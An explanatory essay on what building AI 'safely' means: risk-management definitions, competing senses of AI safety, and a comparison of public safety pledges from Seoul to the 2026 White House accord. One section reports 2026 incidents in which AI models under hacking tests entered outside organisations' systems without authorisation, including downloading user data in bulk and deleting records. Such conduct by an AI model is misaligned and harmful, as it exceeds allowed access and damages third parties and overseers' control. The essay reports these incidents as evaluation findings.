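# Building society and technology "safely": what the phrase means in AI risk management and where its content is disputed

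## Safety, risk and acceptable risk

"Safe" is a technical term in risk management, the methods that engineers, companies and regulators use to find out what could go wrong with a technology and keep the danger within limits. It is also an ordinary word of reassurance, and artificial intelligence (AI) policy mixes the two meanings. A White House accord of 29 September 2026 contains a typical example. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Tom's Hardware), they declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

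It is hard to say what a company would have to do to break that declaration. Reasonable people could disagree over whether a company had developed its model safely if the model injured someone, nearly did so, or merely went on sale before anyone had checked it. The vocabulary of risk management makes clear what such disagreements are about, but it will not settle them.

### The standard definitions

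The usual starting point is Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for the committees that draft product standards. The third edition, *Safety aspects* (2014), starts by defining harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place.

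In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, the safety engineer Ibrahim Habli (2025) describes a hazard in which a vision system misclassifies a "slow down" traffic sign in fog. If the system steers a car, the harm would be a crash injury. The probability of that harm depends on three factors that ISO/IEC list separately: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose that a fleet passes such signs in fog 1,000 times a year, that the system misreads one sign in 100, and that a second sensor catches nine out of ten mistakes. The second sensor then reduces uncaught misreadings from ten a year to one, but the hazard and some residual risk remain.

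ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context based on society's current values. They treat "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. The guide's first edition used a similar definition, "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", which ISO/IEC took from a 1986 guide to general terms.

"Safe" in this sense never means free of risk. ISO/IEC hold that every product carries some residual risk, and they describe the popular idea of safety as protection from all hazards as a misunderstanding. They advise drafters to avoid the word where they can, replacing "safety helmet" with "protective helmet" and "safe floor-covering" with "slip resistant floor-covering", so that people learn what the product does and don't take its name as a guarantee. Ordinary speakers may be less confused than this advice implies.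 Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, found that people often use the comparative "safer", which fits badly with an all-or-nothing meaning.

Under this definition, neither an accident nor a year without one is enough to show whether a system was built safely. A tolerable risk can still lead to harm, and an intolerable one may not do so within a year.

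"Risk tolerance", a closely related term with no entry in Guide 51, is the highest level of risk that an organisation or regulator will accept. It is stated before the decision it governs, because a developer who decides what is tolerable only after seeing the test results can always choose a level that the product meets.

ISO 31000, ISO's general standard for organisations of every kind, defines risk more widely, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. This includes opportunities as well as losses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, it takes its overall structure from ISO 31000 but gives Guide 51 priority on content, because Guide 51 focuses mainly on protecting people from harm.

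ISO 31000 defines risk in terms of objectives, usually those of the organisation managing the risk, so a late product launch is a risk to an AI developer just as an injured customer is. The standard also allows an organisation to treat a risk by transferring it. A developer that insures itself against lawsuits has treated a risk in this sense, but the people its product might injure are in as much danger as before. Ziosi and colleagues exclude such measures and count only those that make harm less likely or less severe.

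Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into five stages. Planning sets the scope, the objectives and the criteria for calling a risk acceptable. Identification finds the sources of risk and the events they could lead to. Analysis estimates likelihood and consequences, evaluation compares the estimates with the criteria, and mitigation reduces the risk until it meets them. ISO/IEC expect drafters and manufacturers to repeat this process.

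### Measuring a risk and accepting it

Analysis and evaluation are separate stages because analysis is empirical and evaluation requires value judgments. Tests on a track can largely establish how often a vision system misreads signs. Whether one uncaught misreading a year is too many depends on who might get hurt, whether they agreed to the risk, and what anyone gains from it.

William Lowrance based his account of safety on this division in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976). He argued that scientists can measure a risk, but that a thing is safe only if people judge its risks acceptable, which they cannot settle by measurement alone. Habli, who cites the book as seminal, similarly defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. Developers commonly make the mistake of concluding that a model is safe because it passed its tests. That conclusion also depends on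 how much risk is acceptable, which cannot be determined from the tests.

The line between the two tasks is not perfectly clean, because values also enter the measurement. In many disciplines, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard technical meaning of "risk" is the statistically expected harm, a usage that the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 brought into risk analysis. An analyst multiplies the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

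expected harm = (probability 1 × severity 1) + (probability 2 × severity 2) + …

Calculating expected harm requires a single scale of severity. Someone has to decide how many broken legs are as bad as one death, or count only deaths, as often happens. Two risks with the same expected harm can also differ in ways people care about. A factory that kills one worker every year has an expected harm of one death a year. So does a factory with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an explosion that kills a thousand people. A town might accept the first factory and refuse the second, and the equal totals would not prove the town wrong.

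Habli goes further and calls risk a social construct, influenced by uncertainties that are hard to quantify, such as the quality of training data and how people will use a tool. This claim seems stronger than the argument requires. People choose which failures to count and how to weigh them, but once they have chosen, the rate at which a car misreads signs does not depend on anyone's opinion.

Lowrance's account also ties safety to acceptance, but people weigh benefits when they accept a risk and mostly leave them out when they call something safe. A patient with a fatal cancer may sensibly accept an experimental drug that kills one in ten of those who take it, yet nobody would call the drug safe. The ISO/IEC definition can blur this distinction because it allows suitability for purpose and cost effectiveness to help determine the tolerable level of risk. An AI developer could therefore argue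 that a dangerous model is safe because it will speed up medical research. That argument might show that the risk is worth taking, but not that it is low, which is what people will usually take "safe" to mean.

### Two systems with the same estimated risk

The philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson also objected, in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006), that if risk is just expected harm, safety cannot simply be its opposite, because safety also depends on how uncertain the estimate of that harm is. Möller had given the underlying reason in *Analysing Safety* (2005): every evaluation of the risk from a technology used in society is an estimate, and a definition that ignores gaps in knowledge leaves out something crucial.

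Two hypothetical systems could each cause an accident that kills ten people. The best estimate of the probability is 1 in 10,000 per year for both, so each has an expected harm of 0.001 deaths a year. The first system has run for decades, and its engineers know how it fails and are confident that the true probability lies between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 5,000. The second is new. Its estimate comes from three experts and two weeks of testing, and none of the experts would be surprised if the true probability were 1 in a million or 1 in 100. If a regulator tolerates a probability of up to 1 in 1,000, the first system meets the limit anywhere in its range, but the second could exceed it tenfold.

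If safety is only a matter of accepting a measured risk, people who accept one chance in 10,000 should call both systems safe. They may reject the second because they do not trust the number, but Lowrance's formula does not require them to ask where it came from. For Möller, Hansson and Peterson, the second system is less safe whatever risk people accept, and most people who had to live next to one of the two would probably agree.

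A good reply is that doubt about an estimate is itself a matter of probability, so a careful analyst should have included it in the estimate. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the true figure for the second system is 1 in 100, and otherwise the original estimate is right. The combined probability is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.0006, which is about six times the figure for the well-studied system. On this view, the two systems never had the same risk, and safety is still the opposite of risk.

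The 5 per cent is the weak point, because when hardly anyone has studied a system, that number is a guess about how good another guess is. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, finds it difficult to see how a calculation could account for the possibility that it is itself wrong. He adds that engineers can never rule out types of failure that nobody has foreseen, and the calculation cannot include a probability for those.

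Hansson gives the example of a shipbuilder who has a convincing plan for an unsinkable boat, with a risk analysis that puts the probability of sinking extremely low. Lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they are expected to save, and the same money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer would install the lifeboats anyway, because the calculations may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. The people who equipped the Titanic also believed it was unsinkable, and they gave it lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

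Much ordinary engineering follows the same reasoning. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 is calculated to bear twice the greatest load it will meet, and the spare strength is meant to cover human error and unknown ways of failing as well as heavy traffic. ISO/IEC rank removing a hazard by design above guarding against it, because even well-designed guards can fail. Möller (2006), in *Safety and decision-making*, argues that defining safety as only the reduction of risk cannot fully explain such principles, since their purpose is partly to reduce uncertainty.

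The dispute over definitions matters less in practice than it might seem, because analysts on both sides need to know how much testing lies behind a probability estimate. This is true whether they fold all the uncertainty into the probability or treat uncertainty as a separate part of safety. A safety claim that gives only the probability is therefore incomplete under either definition.

### What "safely" has to specify

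A promise to build something safely therefore leaves five blanks, and it has a definite content only when someone has filled them in.

1. Which harms. Hansson puts the question as "safe against what?" People blame a bridge's designers if it collapses, but not usually if someone jumps off it. ISO/IEC cover health, property and the environment, and they include harm from misuse that a supplier could reasonably foresee. Some writers on AI extend the list to discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions. Habli leaves open whether these belong under "safety" or under a broader heading such as responsible AI, but wants developers to consider them systematically in either case.

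2. To whom. The people at risk may be a product's users, or bystanders who never chose to have anything to do with it. ISO/IEC ask drafters to pay special attention to vulnerable consumers, such as children and people who cannot read a warning, because a product can be harmless to most of its users and still dangerous to them. Habli asks in addition whether the benefits and the risks fall on the same people.

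3. How much risk. A usable answer gives a severity, a probability, and a period of time or amount of use. The general definition of safety cannot supply it: in a vocabulary entry on energy storage systems, IEC notes that risk that is not tolerable "should be defined case by case". Aviation and nuclear regulators use numerical limits, while other regimes rely on a standard in words or on comparison with a baseline.

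4. Who judges. "The current values of society" is not the name of anyone who can make a decision. ISO/IEC allow the risk assessment itself to fall either to a standards committee or to the manufacturer. Habli thinks that the people affected should take part, directly or through representatives they trust, such as regulators. A company that sets its own risk tolerance and then announces that it has met it has done the whole job alone.

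5. On what evidence. The comparison of the two systems shows why this belongs on the list. Habli recommends a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It sets out the assumptions and the degree of confidence, so that other people can look for mistakes in the reasoning.

With the blanks filled in, a carmaker might promise that misread signs will seriously injure at most one pedestrian for every 100,000 cars in a year of normal driving, including in fog. The promise would also state that the transport regulator chose that limit and that an independent laboratory has checked the test records behind the estimate. An outsider could find out whether that was false. The accord's sentence about developing technology "safely" leaves all five blanks empty on its own, so a company accused of breaking it could fill them in afterwards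 to suit its defence.

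## What different people mean by building AI safely

People who promise to build AI safely fill in those five blanks in different ways, often without saying so. *AI Safety Part I*, Stamos's slides for a Stanford course, includes four kinds of problem under AI safety. The examples are an artificial general intelligence that pursues the wrong goals, a self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian, a criminal who commits fraud with faked video, and mass job loss. A company could work hard on one of these problems and do nothing about the other three.

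Companies, researchers and campaigners mostly use the phrase in six overlapping senses, and many people mean more than one of them.

### Product safety: no intolerable harm in the intended use

Engineers usually call a product safe if it does no intolerable harm when people use it as its maker intended. Habli applies this idea to "the use of AI", treating safety as a property of the whole system, including the people who work with a model and their working conditions. A diagnostic model may be safe in a hospital where doctors have time to check its suggestions, but unsafe in one that uses it to make up for a shortage of doctors.

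This approach works best for a product with a definite purpose. Habli complains that developers of general-purpose models often avoid naming one. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, suggests borrowing from self-driving cars the "operational design domain", a description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work properly. A developer might specify a chatbot that answers billing questions from a phone company's adult customers, and assessors could then list what might go wrong. Khlaaf considers the risks of a general model intractable to evaluate without such limits, because it has too many possible uses. That seems right about the total risk, but developers can still test for particular dangers, such as how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon, without listing every use.

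Product safety mostly leaves out deliberate harm. Habli treats malicious harm as a security event rather than an accident, although ISO/IEC include misuse that a supplier could reasonably foresee. Product safety also leaves out harm that no single product causes, such as unemployment from the spread of thousands of individually harmless products.

### Catastrophe avoidance

Many AI safety researchers are concerned with a narrower risk, that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) collects examples of people who define the whole field this way. For instance, David Dalrymple and colleagues described "The AI Safety Problem" in 2024 as the threat that sufficiently advanced systems may pose to human survival or human power.

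*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the tradition to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI as a threat to human existence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned the worry into problems engineers could work on, such as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published an open letter on the risk of extinction.

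In a 2023 interview, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave the usual reason for this priority, which is that the other problems with AI cease to matter once everyone is extinct. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes him critically. His argument is hard to fault on severity, but how to divide effort also depends on how likely extinction is and what anyone can do about it. A developer could also avoid catastrophe while selling a chatbot that gives thousands of people dangerous medical advice, and the argument provides no reason to call that chatbot safe.

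Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a much wider definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on bias, privacy and misinformation therefore belongs as much as work on extinction risk. They judge a definition by whether it explains what the field's central projects have in common and whether adopting it would reduce harm.

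Their stronger argument is about what the projects have in common. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods apply to small and large harms alike. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text its developers trained it on. A definition limited to future catastrophes would separate the study of the two. They also reject a definition limited to the methods of safety engineering, because it would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to act against people.

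To show that their definition would reduce harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a research community that ranks projects purely by how much harm each is expected to prevent. They compare it with communities that consider only future catastrophes or only engineering projects. They argue that the unrestricted community should do best because it can still prioritize preventing catastrophes whenever that would do the most good.

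This is close to true by definition, because anyone who always picks the most useful project will beat someone who works under a restriction. Real funders and journals do not choose that well. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that technical work on existing systems is easier to do and assess. A broad field might therefore drift towards harms that are easy to measure, and a separate field could protect neglected work on rare disasters. Their thought experiment cannot show which arrangement would work better in practice.

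In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) also favour a broad conception. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search closed on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 distinct papers, to which they added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After screening titles and abstracts and reading the remaining papers in full, they kept 383.

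Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with systems that fail on noisy data or outliers. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. They conclude that AI safety continues older work on the safety of technology. They worry that a field known only for its warnings of extinction will put off researchers, mislead the public, and lead people who doubt the warnings to resist safety measures in general.

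The review is good evidence that a lot of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but poor evidence of how much. A search for "robust" is bound to find many papers on noisy data, and the review left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on catastrophic risk first appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these omissions.

### Human control: the system does what people intend

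Altman and Pachocki (2026) write in *Built for broad benefit*, a statement of OpenAI's plans, that powerful systems "must remain safe, aligned with human intent, and subject to human control." Read literally, their sentence lists safety separately from alignment and control. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* comes closer to equating safety with control, because it describes the purpose of the foundation's work on "AI model safety" as solidifying humanity's control of the models people create.

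Control deserves its prominence because every other safeguard becomes less reliable if a system ignores instructions or resists being switched off. The difficulty is deciding whose intentions count. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that people use "alignment" to mean agreement with either a particular user or society's values. A model that helps a con artist is aligned with its user but not with society's values.

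Khlaaf objects that this reading confuses safety with a system meeting its requirements, and gives the example of a self-driving car. The car must get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake or swerve sharply. A car could meet the first requirement by cutting someone off. Engineers therefore look for harm that a system could do while working exactly as specified, including harm that comes from what it was intended to do.

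Khlaaf also denies that alignment is part of safety, which is harder to accept. If a system's disobedience could injure people, a safety analysis has to include how likely it is to disobey. But the objection does show that obedience is not enough for safety. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds that in agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools), unsafe behaviour can emerge from the tools, the memory and the repeated cycles of action even when the underlying model is well aligned.

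### Rights, social groups and the system's setting

Researchers in AI ethics often start from the people a system affects, asking whether it discriminates, invades privacy or makes decisions that nobody can challenge. Silva and Oduro argue that AI cannot be safe while anti-Black racism goes unaddressed, and they measured how much attention the subject gets.

One study used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5 per cent to 6.4 per cent and overtook the share on ethics. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

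The comparison between 11 and 78 per cent depends partly on how Silva and Oduro classified papers. They gave each paper exactly one label. They defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, and safety as research on highly capable systems, misuse and catastrophic risk. Robustness went under a third label. A paper on racial bias in a chatbot would normally be classed as ethics. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found a broader field of safety research, but they counted robustness as part of it, so the two studies disagree more about what "safety" means than about the papers themselves.

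Another of Silva and Oduro's findings does not depend on the labels. Leading companies publish safety frameworks, which set out how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Most of these frameworks, though not Nvidia's or Cohere's, contain no threshold at which discrimination would require the company to act. A company can therefore keep every promise in a typical framework while its model systematically disadvantages Black applicants for housing.

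A separate argument, popular with many of the same people, is that safety depends on the context in which a model is used and so isn't a property of the model itself. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made it in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), which is mainly about misuse. Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link. The text may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A developer could therefore prevent the model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails.

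Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model. For example, email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses already stop many phishing messages, whether a person or a model wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor still think a model should refuse to produce material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to their sweeping title. It argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that developers have to work out which. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also say that work on models is useful. But their argument has become weaker since 2024 for models used as agents. An agent that registers the web address, builds the fake page and sends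 the messages has information about most of the crime and could reasonably refuse, while a model that only writes an email has information about a fragment of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that responsibility is unclear if safety depends on the setting in which a model is used. They suspect that companies like to think of safety as a property of models partly because this gives a simple rule for liability, under which the company pays only if its guarantee about the model fails. If safety depends on the setting, the developer and the business that deployed the model can blame each other.

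### Resilience: a society that can absorb the technology

Altman and Pachocki write in a footnote to their plan that cars became broadly beneficial only because societies built systems around them: "seatbelts, traffic laws, drivers' licenses, crash testing, and road ..." They want society to do something similar for AI, which they call resilience. The OpenAI Foundation says that OpenAI's early team expected the benefits of AI to depend mainly on solving alignment, and that it now regards alignment as "only one part of the puzzle".

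Narayanan and Kapoor also support resilience, although they are far more doubtful about superintelligence than OpenAI's leaders. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they adopt a definition of resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm. Their measures include protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government, requiring incident reports, and protecting whistleblowers. They also favour wider access to powerful AI, so that a few companies do not control it, but concede that this could make a superintelligent system harder to contain.

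When a company promises to build technology safely, the developer has to act, through training, testing, safeguards and limits on who can use the model. If the aim is to build a safe society with AI in it, legislatures, courts, banks, hospitals and schools have to act as well. A better spam filter or a stock of vaccines then counts as an AI safety measure, although neither changes any AI system. A company controls only part of this broader result, so it can promise only its own contribution, and it has to say what that is.

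The footnote does not say who should do the equivalent work for AI. Car manufacturers have to pay for much of the work on seatbelts and crash tests, because these concern the car itself, while the state is responsible for licences, traffic laws and roads. An AI developer can therefore endorse the whole list without saying how much of the equivalent work it will do. Narayanan and Kapoor note that defences outside the model impose a great cost on the rest of society. They think developers ought to bear some of that cost, since they profit from the technology, but that there is no legal means of making them do so.

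The comparison with cars also has a problem of timing. A Daily Sabah news report paraphrased OpenAI's plan as saying that AI can be made safe once society builds the right guardrails, as it "eventually" did for cars. People died in crashes for decades before those protections were in place. Societies could learn from the crashes because each one killed a few people and left everyone else able to change the law, which would not be possible after a catastrophe that nobody survived.

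Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They add that strong defences against human criminals would also help against a rogue AI system. That is a reason to build the defences under any reading of "safely", but anyone who puts a substantial probability on catastrophe will want something more.

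### Prohibition: no superintelligence until it is safe

Some campaigners think companies should not build the most powerful systems at all for now. The best-known appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. The statement has gathered 71,390 signatures. Bloomberg covered it on 22 October 2025 in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The signatories also include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

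The statement shifts the burden of proof to developers, who would have to convince scientists and the public before building anything. It does not specify how sure the scientists must be or how much risk they may accept. The condition for lifting the ban uses the word "safely", so it depends on a definition from elsewhere. The accompanying text lists both extinction and civil liberties as concerns, and a scientist who cares only about extinction might be satisfied long before one who cares about both.

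US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further on 3 September 2026, when they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the full text had not yet been released and that support in Congress was unclear. The bill has not become law.

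The bill's ban on superintelligence differs from the 2025 statement because it is permanent, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A developer could not end the ban by proving that a system was safe. Only the bill's pause on other advanced AI resembles the statement's idea of waiting for assurance.

The bill also sets a much lower threshold than the 2025 statement, which is about systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar would ban any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That could cover systems already on sale, depending on how a court understood "a broad range".

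A ban on future systems would not address most present harms, such as those from a biased hiring tool. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restrictions can make things worse by concentrating the technology in fewer hands and depriving defenders of tools for finding software flaws, while determined attackers train their own models. This objection is stronger against broad limits on existing kinds of AI than against a ban on systems that nobody has built yet, because defenders do not rely on unbuilt systems. The low threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill makes it harder to distinguish the two kinds of restriction.

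### Three test cases

Whether an event counts as safe depends on which reading is used. Examples include a model writing an ordinary email that a criminal later uses for fraud, a government using a reliable face recognition system to track the whole population, and the 2026 incidents in which models under test entered real outside systems.

| Reading | Email for fraud | Mass surveillance | Testing incidents |
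|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety | Safe, unless the misuse was foreseeable and the risk too high | Safe if only physical harm counts | The tests were unsafe; no verdict on the released product |
| Catastrophe avoidance | Safe | Safe, unless it could make a dictatorship permanent | No catastrophe, but a warning |
| Human control | Safe if the user's intentions count | Safe if the government's intentions count | Unsafe |
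| Rights and setting | Depends on the defences around the model | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Resilience | Safe if filters and banks stop most fraud | Unsafe, unless courts and the press can restrain the government | Unsafe, because outside defences failed |
| Prohibition | Permitted | Permitted | Outside the 2025 statement; grounds for a pause under the 2026 bill |

In the email case, it matters that few requests are criminal. Suppose a model writes a million business emails a day and 100 of them are for fraud. If the text doesn't reveal which ones, a model that refuses one request in ten will stop about 10 frauds and block nearly 100,000 honest messages. It would be odd to call a model unsafe for writing the emails instead.

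The developer may still be able to act against misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think criminals are much easier to spot from an account's history, which may contain hundreds of requests, than from a single request. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes work of this kind by Anthropic's investigators, who disrupted malicious operations, including scams and surveillance, between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases don't show how many operations went unnoticed, but they do show that a company can act against fraud even when its model has made no mistake.

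Surveillance is the hardest case for anyone who equates safety with control, because a system can obey its operators and identify people correctly and still cause harm. Khlaaf's point that harm can come from the intention itself applies here. Better engineering could stop a system from confusing one face with another, but it would also make surveillance more effective for a government that wants to watch everybody.

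The wide definition of safety as harm prevention partly covers government mass surveillance, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini count privacy and surveillance among the harms. But they also say that questions of power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm. A citizen may object to the government having such power even if it has not yet used it against anyone. Mass surveillance is also a problem for resilience, which relies on courts, legislatures and a free press, because a government that carries it out may be able to weaken all three.

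On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic then reported incidents of its own, eventually four, in which Claude models entered the systems of outside organisations during hacking exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left the connection open. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the exercise, and one model stopped its attack when it realised that its environment was real.

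The damage seems to have been small, although in one incident a model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. By ordinary risk-management standards, a small loss does not show that the tests were safe, since the same failure might have done far more damage elsewhere. People who care mainly about control have the clearest grounds for calling the tests unsafe, because the models acted against real companies without authorisation and Anthropic did not discover one January incident until August. People who care only about catastrophe can say that none occurred, but Sanders and Casar cite the incidents as a reason to pause.

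The incidents are also evidence about whether safety is a property of the model or of its setting. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet, which supports the view that the setting matters. It then recreated the misconfigured exercise and gave it to several models. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Because the exercise was the same, the difference must come from the models. Anthropic warns that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real world, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety is not a model property.

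It also counts against an assumption in Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, that a system without common sense will fail at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. Anthropic admits that it found no warning signs of misbehaviour this severe in its checks before release.

Keeping a test environment off the internet is an old idea. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report on points of agreement among AI researchers, notes that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them. It adds that market incentives alone had not been enough to make companies use those mitigations.

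## What the general safety pledges say

Since 2023, governments have tried to make up for weak market incentives by asking AI companies to promise safety in public. Several companies made an early set of promises at the White House in July 2023. In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the Biden administration wrote that companies must make sure their products are "safe before introducing them to the public", which it explained as testing the systems, letting outsiders test them, assessing biological, cybersecurity and societal risks, and publishing the results. A company could do all of this and find that its model was dangerous. The administration did not specify which results should prevent a release, so "safe" here comes close to meaning "tested".

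The eight commitments that followed applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market. They covered discrimination and privacy as well as weapons and hacking. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

Governments made their own declaration that November at Bletchley Park in England. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they affirmed that AI should be designed, developed, deployed and used "in a manner that is safe". That sentence does not specify who must ensure this. Tech Digest's *Countries agree to responsible AI development in Bletchley Declaration* (2023) reported that 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the text. The countries also agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious,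 even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not.

### The four main texts since then

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government announced them as "new commitments to develop AI safely" in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The White House accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, followed on 29 September 2026. The Tribune reported that President Donald Trump signed it alongside the company leaders.

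The other two texts are British and more recent. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that works on transatlantic relations, published the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December 2026 (*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). The Manchester Compact is still a proposal, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham put to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out what he wants it to contain.

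| | Seoul commitments | White House accord | Dumfries House Principles | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed or proposed it | 16 companies | Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Companies helped to draft it; accounts differ on whether any signed | Proposed by Burnham; no signatories yet |
| What it asks for | A published safety framework with thresholds for severe risks | Four layers of controls and audits | Conduct in line with ten principles | Human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit |
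| Level of risk | Each company sets its own thresholds | None | None; some red lines await international agreement | None so far |
| Who checks | Mainly the company itself | An internal team, an auditor the company hires, and a board committee | Nobody | Independent experts, not yet named |
| What follows a breach | No penalty | The company fixes the problem; no penalty announced | No penalty | Not yet specified |

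### Seoul: a limit that each company chooses

The Seoul signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in early 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

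In its framework, a company has to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It has to explain how it chose them, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and describe what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may then continue only if it assesses that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, the company must not develop or deploy the model at all.

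This follows the usual order of risk management, which is to set the criterion before estimating the risk. But in Seoul the governments and companies agreed that each company would write its own criterion, instead of agreeing on a common one.

The companies also have a lot of freedom in choosing the kind of criterion. A note at the end of the commitments allows them to define thresholds by "estimates of risk", a model's capabilities, its safeguards, the setting in which people use it, or other factors. One company could decide not to release a model if the yearly chance of the model contributing to a mass poisoning is above 1 in 100,000. Another could decide to add safeguards once a model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. Both would count as thresholds under the Seoul commitments, but only the first states a level of risk. To work out the level of risk from the second, a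 reader would need much more information, such as how many people would try and how well the safeguards work.

The note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. This rules out the vaguest promises, such as to stop if things become too dangerous, but it does not make different companies' thresholds comparable. Yi Zeng, director of the Center for Long-term AI in China, raised this issue on the day of the announcement by calling for "interoperable" thresholds. His comment appears in the UK government's release among more than 20 others, mostly from the signatories and other supporters.

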